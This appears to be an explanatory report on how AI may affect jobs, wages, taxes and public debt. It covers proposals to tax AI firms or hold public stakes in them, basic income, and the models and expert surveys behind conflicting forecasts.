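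OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, suggests "higher taxes on capital gains at the top", taxes on corporate income and "taxes related to automated labor" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It also proposes rewarding companies that keep and train workers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the paper a starting point, not a prescription (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic didn't answer Osmonbekov's questions about whether they support the taxes that Congress is considering.

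Democrats won control of Congress in November. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that they plan many new bills on AI and data centers. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027. A new tax would also need President Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Republicans aren't united against the idea. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called the push to tax AI companies "not bad".

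### Public ownership and basic income

A government could own part of the companies that profit from AI instead of taxing those profits every year. A public fund holding these stakes would collect more if AI succeeded and less if it disappointed. It would act as insurance because its income would be highest if profits had replaced wages, which is when wage taxes would raise least.

The fund in Sanders's bill would be worth about $7 trillion, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026). A 4% annual payout would come to $280 billion, or a little over $800 for each American. Since the fund would own half of each company, the estimate implies that the companies are together worth around $14 trillion. The fund would lose half its value if their share prices halved.

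A one-time tax that takes shares investors already own doesn't discourage past investments, but it could discourage future ones, because investors may doubt that the tax will happen only once. Korinek and Lockwood consider taxes on existing capital impractical for this reason, and prefer that governments buy shares with tax revenue. Buying shares would be slower, and taxpayers would have to pay prices that already reflect high hopes for AI.

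OpenAI's paper also proposes a fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI and the wider economy, but The Decoder notes that the paper doesn't specify who would pay for it. AI companies could also promise to share any exceptionally large profits. This would avoid a fight over taxes, but companies would have to agree while such profits still seemed unlikely.

A universal basic income would spread money more widely than any of these funds could at first. Paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 265 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or 11% of GDP in a $30 trillion economy. Sanders's fund could cover less than a tenth of that. A 16% tax on all consumption could cover the whole amount. Everyone would pay the same rate, but anyone who spent less than $75,000 a year would receive more than they paid, so the combination would redistribute a lot of money.

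Alaska offers some evidence on how people respond to such payments. The state has sent residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in 2022 that the dividend hadn't reduced employment overall, although more people worked part time. A payment of $12,000 a year could have larger effects than this small dividend.

### Cut taxes on work, or tax AI?

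Governments could support jobs by making workers cheaper to employ instead of making AI more expensive. The five-percentage-point payroll tax cut discussed earlier would do this, but it would cost about 12% of federal revenue, or $600 billion a year. A 3% tax on AI sales could replace that revenue only if AI companies sold $20 trillion in services a year, equal to two-thirds of today's US economy.

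A 3% tax on all consumption would raise about the same $600 billion, though the rate would have to be higher if Congress exempted spending such as rent and health care. A worker who earned $50,000 and spent it all would gain up to $2,500 from the payroll tax cut and pay about $1,500 in consumption tax. Retirees and owners of capital would pay the difference. The worker's employer would also have slightly less reason to replace her. But the swap would help only people who have jobs, and those already out of work would just pay higher prices.

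Bunn and Muresianu, in *Will the AI Apocalypse Come for the Tax Code?*, mention the billionaire John Arnold's idea of going further and taxing labor at a lower rate than capital. That would slow automation and raise money from profits, but it could also leave workers with fewer machines to use, so they would produce and earn less. The loss would be small if most profits were rents and large if they were normal returns. Nobody knows yet how much of AI companies' future profits will be rents, because that depends on how much competition they face.

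In an August 2026 article for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel argue that this debate overlooks the more immediate danger of federal debt, which is already rising fast, while widespread job loss from AI is less certain. They fear that a narrow tax on AI would create a "fiscal illusion" by letting politicians claim to have solved a budget problem that the tax could barely reduce. They would instead strengthen taxes on all capital income, for example by raising corporate and capital gains rates or taxing gains that now escape tax when the owner dies.

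A small tax on AI services would reduce the debt much less than a higher tax on capital income could. If AI companies sold $1 trillion worth of services a year, a 3% tax would raise $30 billion a year, or 0.1% of GDP. Over 30 years, that would lower the debt by about 3 percentage points of GDP, not counting interest saved. In Dynan and colleagues' scenario with the largest job losses, raising the tax rate on the new capital income from 15% to 20% would lower the debt by about 20 points.

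Their case is weaker as a reason to postpone help for workers. A wave of layoffs would itself add to the debt. Benefits, retraining and lower taxes on wages work best if they are in place before the layoffs begin. Broader taxes on capital could pay for that help whether or not AI destroys many jobs. But they would reduce some investment and wouldn't give an employer much reason to keep a $100,000 worker when AI costs $30,000.

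## Why do economists who agree about firms disagree about the nation?

Even complete data on every firm that uses AI would not show what AI does to a whole country, so economists also have to make assumptions, for example about how fast AI spreads or how much of their profits owners spend. Different assumptions lead to very different forecasts. Some economists seem to disagree only because they are forecasting different things, such as unemployment over two years and public debt over thirty.

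### What comparisons miss

Researchers usually measure a technology's effect by comparing workers, firms or regions that are highly exposed to it with others that aren't. Suppose they find that employment growth was two percentage points lower in cities that use a lot of AI than in cities that use little. If half of all workers live in each kind of city, at least three very different situations could produce this gap:

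| | Cities with a lot of AI | Cities with little AI | Gap | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI affects only the cities that use it | −2% | 0% | 2 points | −1% |
| AI also creates jobs everywhere | +1% | +3% | 2 points | +2% |
| AI also destroys jobs everywhere | −6% | −4% | 2 points | −5% |

AI could create jobs in every city by making products cheaper, which leaves customers with more to spend, or destroy jobs in every city if displaced workers bought less from firms across the country. Researchers would find the same gap between cities either way, because an effect that all cities share cancels out when they subtract one city's result from another's.

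Economists call this the missing intercept problem. The economist Benjamin Moll's lecture slides, *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, explain it with an equation for how government spending affects regional output. Applied to AI and jobs, the equation becomes:

change in a city's employment = α + β × the city's own use of AI + γ × average use of AI in the country

A comparison between cities estimates β, but the national effect is β + γ. In the table, β is the same in every row, while γ is zero in the first row, positive in the second and negative in the third. Moll suspects there is no general way to find γ. Researchers have to make assumptions about how cities affect one another, and their estimate of the national effect depends on those assumptions.

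The 19% employment gap for young American workers in exposed occupations has the same limitation. Young people's employment grew in other occupations, so their total employment in the ADP payroll data fell by only about 2%. Some of that growth may have come from people who would otherwise have entered exposed occupations. Someone who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer widens the gap by lowering employment in exposed occupations and raising it in others, but total employment does not change.

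Effects inside firms can also be too small to see nationally. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues studied nearly all US online job vacancies from 2010 to 2018. Workplaces that adopted AI cut hiring for non-AI jobs, but the researchers could not detect an effect on total employment or wages in the occupations and industries most exposed to AI. Other employers may have hired the people these workplaces didn't, or too few workplaces may have used AI at the time to make a detectable difference.

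### From one town's robots to the whole country

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) set out every step from local data to a national estimate. Between 1993 and 2007, US firms added about 120,000 industrial robots, or one for every thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local labor markets with different mixes of industries. They used the spread of robots in Europe to separate the effect of better technology from other changes in American factories.

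| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Affected area, compared with others | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a job | −0.39 percentage points | −0.2 percentage points |
| Hourly wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs lost per robot | about 6 | about 3.3 |

Applying the local figure to the whole country would imply that the new robots reduced employment by about 756,000 jobs. The national estimate implies a smaller loss, about 400,000, because people elsewhere gain. If robots make cars cheaper to build in Detroit, drivers in Denver have more money to spend on other things, and shareholders across the country receive part of the profit.

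The local data can't measure those gains, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate them with a model. They assume, among other things, that robots cut the cost of a task by about 30%, that one robot does the work of three people, and that households across the country share the profits. They advise more caution about the national figures than about the local ones. In a 2017 draft, they put the employment effect at 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points.

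Their model also assumes that everything the country produces gets sold. In it, employment falls because wages drop and people choose to work less, not because firms run out of customers. We therefore can't use the national figure to judge whether automation could cause a slump.

The local results suggest that lost spending matters within a town. Jobs also disappeared in construction, shops and personal services, where there were few robots. If a robot does the work of three people but its area loses six jobs, lower spending by displaced workers may explain part of the additional loss. This is the demand externality that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe, at least on a small scale. Whether it also exists nationally depends on what the drivers in Denver and the shareholders do with their gains.

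### What economists and AI experts expect

The most detailed survey of expert opinion is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, it collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Participants made an overall forecast, and then separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, at no higher cost. Economists gave that scenario a 14% chance on average, compared with 47% for the moderate scenario and 39% for the slow one.

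These are the median forecasts for 2050:

| | At the start of 2025 | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid AI | AI experts, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Labor share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |

The growth figures are five-year averages, and the labor share is for 2025 as a whole. By the survey's estimate, AI would cause a little over half of the fall in the labor force in the economists' rapid scenario, and an aging population and other trends would cause the rest.

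There is a lot of uncertainty around the medians. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts for rapid AI, the result was about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050. Even the AI experts' median is mild compared with some warnings from the industry. Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. According to Angelo, by May 2026 he was saying that AI might change and multiply jobs instead of destroying them.

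The survey by Karger and colleagues has weaknesses. It took about eight hours, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted finished it. People without strong views on AI may have been less willing to spend that long on it. The survey also showed participants historical data for each question, which may have pulled their forecasts toward the past.

The Yale Budget Lab took the 2.5% productivity growth in its debt projections from this survey, where it was the economists' median forecast for 2030 if AI makes moderate progress. The economists did not think growth that fast was the most likely outcome. Their overall forecast, which allows for every scenario, was 2.0%, compared with 1.8% over the past decade. If the effect on debt shrinks in proportion, productivity growth of 2.0% would lower debt in 2035 by about 5% of GDP, rather than the 18% in Yale's most favorable case.

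Other surveys seem to contradict one another until one reads the questions:

| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Booth's Clark Center, US economists, May 2026 | Will AI substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over ten years? | Under 10% agreed, a quarter disagreed, almost two-thirds were uncertain |
| The same survey | Will AI hurt the earning potential of many highly skilled workers over ten years? | Over half agreed, 13% disagreed, 36% were uncertain |
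| Indeed's Hiring Lab, economists, mid-2026 | Will AI help or hurt US employment over the next year? | 52% expected at least a mild drag, 35% a gain, 13% no effect |

Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports the first two results, and Hiring Lab reports the third. An economist could expect AI to hold back hiring next year without expecting a large rise in unemployment by 2036. The earnings question also matters because workers who kept their jobs at lower pay would spend less and pay less tax, even if unemployment didn't rise.

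### Seven assumptions that change the answer

Most of the disagreement about AI's effect on spending and public revenue comes from seven assumptions:

| Assumption | Optimists expect | Pessimists expect | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's speed and reach | Firms take decades to reorganize around AI | AI can do most jobs within years, and firms adopt it quickly | Whether retirement and job changes can absorb the losses |
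| New tasks | New work for people appears as fast as old work disappears | AI does much of the new work too | Whether labor's share of income keeps falling |
| Reemployment | Displaced workers soon earn about as much as before | They earn much less or find nothing | How much one firm's job cuts hurt other firms' sales, and how much wage tax is lost |
| Owners' spending | Owners spend or invest what they gain | Owners save it, and investment doesn't rise | Whether firms can sell everything the economy can produce |
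| AI pricing | Competition passes the savings on to customers | A few AI companies keep the savings as profit | Whether buyers or owners gain, and how much profit there is to tax |
| Policy response | Central banks and governments act in time | They act late or not at all | Whether the same technology leads to a boom or a slump |
| Where profits are taxable | The country that uses AI can tax the profits from it | The profits go to owners abroad | How much revenue countries that import AI lose |

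Few people are optimistic about every part of the economy, and good news for one part can be bad for another. If competition makes AI cheap, customers have more to spend, but the budget worsens in Price and Suresh's scenarios because there is less profit to tax. Rapid AI progress would displace more workers, but the growth it brings lowers the debt in Dynan and colleagues' projections.

### Disputes about facts

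Some forecasts use the same formula and differ only in the numbers. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected predictions that range from 0.07 to 30 extra percentage points of growth a year. The lowest is from Daron Acemoglu, who estimated AI's effect on productivity over ten years by multiplying four numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI can do × share of those worth automating × labor cost saved × labor's share of costs

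*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses almost the same formula and gets a gain 28 times as large:

| | Tasks AI can do | Worth automating | Labor cost saved | Labor's share of costs | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% |
| *Scaling Laws* | 20% | 100% | 175% | 57% | 20% |
| *Scaling Laws*, with the saving corrected | 20% | 100% | 64% | 57% | 7% |

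The 175% comes from experiments on how much faster professionals work with newer models, and it measures extra output rather than lower cost. A worker who gets 2.75 times as much done costs 64% less per task. Acemoglu's formula uses the cost saving, so 7% is a fairer comparison than 20%.

That is still ten times Acemoglu's estimate, mainly because the two use different shares of tasks worth automating. *Scaling Laws* assumes that firms will automate everything AI can do, because AI costs so little compared with professional pay. This ignores the cost of integrating AI and paying people to check its results, so the assumed share is probably too high. But Acemoglu's share, 23%, comes from research on computer vision, and the share may be much larger for language models. The Penn Wharton Budget Model and an International Monetary Fund study of Europe also use 23%, so their low forecasts give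 his less independent support than they seem to. The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into the formula and got 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's 0.07.

Cunningham concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues tested this idea on their survey and found instead that economists disagreed much more about what powerful AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive. A quarter of the economists gave rapid AI progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But the typical economist thought rapid progress would raise growth by only about one percentage point, so that difference changes an overall forecast by only about a tenth of a point. When all the economists assumed rapid progress, a quarter of them forecast growth of 2.9%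 or less by 2030 and another quarter forecast 4.5% or more, a gap of at least 1.6 points.

This result depends on the survey's economists being right that even rapid progress would have a modest effect. Someone who thinks rapid progress could raise growth to 18% a year would change their forecast a lot if its probability rose from 7% to 20%. Cunningham's conclusion fits the most extreme published forecasts better, because they assume that AI will eventually do all work.

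### How fast could displacement happen?

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh make one of the best arguments for rapid displacement in a 2024 paper that Cunningham summarizes. They rank tasks by how much computing power each requires. In their model, AI can do every task below a certain level, and that level rises as computing power grows. The computing power used to train the most advanced systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would multiply by about a million in ten years.

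Wages can rise at first. The economy needs every kind of task, so work that only people can do becomes more valuable as machines make everything else cheaper. But once too few of these tasks remain to occupy all workers, the other workers must compete with machines, and wages drop toward what a machine costs. In the scenario where AI takes 20 years to learn every task, growth reaches about 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts this growth with Acemoglu's forecast. After ten years at 18%, an economy would be about five times as large, whereas Acemoglu estimates that AI would make it less than 1% more productive in that time.

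If Korinek and Suh are right, steady wages today don't rule out a collapse later, because their model predicts steady or rising wages until AI reaches the threshold. Past automation would also be a poor guide, because it always left plenty of work for people. The argument is weaker if some tasks are too complex for any machine. In the version of the model where task complexity has no upper limit, people always have work that AI can't do, and wages keep rising.

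Organizations may also be slow to use what AI can do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organizations change than on those capabilities. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks whose results people can check and how well it does on open-ended ones. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues similarly explained their modest forecasts by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity much.

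Electricity may be a misleading precedent. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors, while an office can start using AI on the computers it already has. But a hospital still has to decide who checks an AI's diagnoses and who is responsible for mistakes, and a better model doesn't settle either question. Displacement will therefore probably be faster in work such as programming, where results are easy to test, than in work that depends on judgment and trust.

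The pace of job loss matters because people leave occupations anyway. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. An occupation with a million workers could lose a quarter of its jobs over ten years without layoffs if employers didn't replace the people who retired. If the same jobs disappeared in two years, retirement would account for only about 50,000 of them, and the other 200,000 workers would be laid off. Dynan and colleagues assume a moderate pace in their scenarios and say that a faster one would be more disruptive. Even a slow decline would hurt young people, who would find few openings in that occupation for ten years.

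### Disputes about how the economy works

Better data on AI would not settle every argument, because some models rule out a shortfall in spending that others are designed to study. The models by Restrepo, by Korinek and Lockwood, and by Bastani and colleagues, who study European budgets, all assume that the economy sells everything it produces. They may be right about wages and taxes in the long run, but they are not evidence that a slump won't happen. The models by Imas and by Fornaro and Wolf allow spending to fall short, so a slump is possible in them, but its severity depends heavily on their assumptions about investment and interest rates.

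The pessimistic models also leave things out. A researcher could perfectly measure the cost of integrating AI and still reach a different conclusion than Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas did, just by assuming that someone receives that money and spends it.

Economists can test some of these differences. If weak spending is the problem, inflation should usually fall as unemployment rises. If the problem is that displaced workers lack the right skills, employers in other industries should be raising pay to fill vacancies. The two problems need different policies, even if unemployment is the same.

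### Two years or thirty?

Citrini Research imagines a crash within two years, while Dynan and colleagues estimate debt 30 years from now and deliberately leave out AI's immediate effects. Both could be right, because an economy could go through a severe slump in the late 2020s and still be 16% larger in 2056 than it would have been without AI.

A short crisis can still change the long-run result. Federal debt rose from about 35% of GDP in 2007 to about 70% in 2012, mostly because of the Great Recession and the government's response to it. That increase of about 35 points is nearly as large as the 39-point reduction that faster growth produces over 30 years in Dynan and colleagues' first scenario. A projection that leaves out the first few years could therefore be too optimistic even about its final year.

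The robot study's results also depend on the period. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended it from 2007 to 2014, the local effect on employment was about 40% smaller, but the effect on wages was about 40% larger. They suggest that wages kept adjusting, which may have brought some jobs back. Economists could therefore disagree about whether towns were recovering, depending on whether they looked only at employment or only at wages.

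### What will governments do?

Many budget projections assume that Congress leaves the law unchanged because forecasters need a fixed starting point, not because they predict there will be no new policies. Axios points out that widespread job losses could push Congress to offer more help than current law provides and to shift taxes toward capital. More help would make the debt higher than projected, while higher taxes on capital would make it lower.

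Arguments about a slump are often about how governments would respond. Citrini Research and Citadel Securities, for example, could agree on what would happen if governments did nothing and disagree only about whether governments would act in time. Economics is little help in predicting that, because it depends on elections, how sudden the job losses are and who loses their job.

People with similar forecasts still want governments to do different things. In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists and the public made fairly similar predictions about growth and employment. But 57% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists, who preferred retraining (72%) and better unemployment insurance (62%). Economists expected a basic income of $1,000 a month, paid for by a 15% sales tax, to leave growth unchanged and to reduce the share of adults working or looking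 for work by two percentage points by 2030. Still, 37% of them supported it, as did nearly half of the public.
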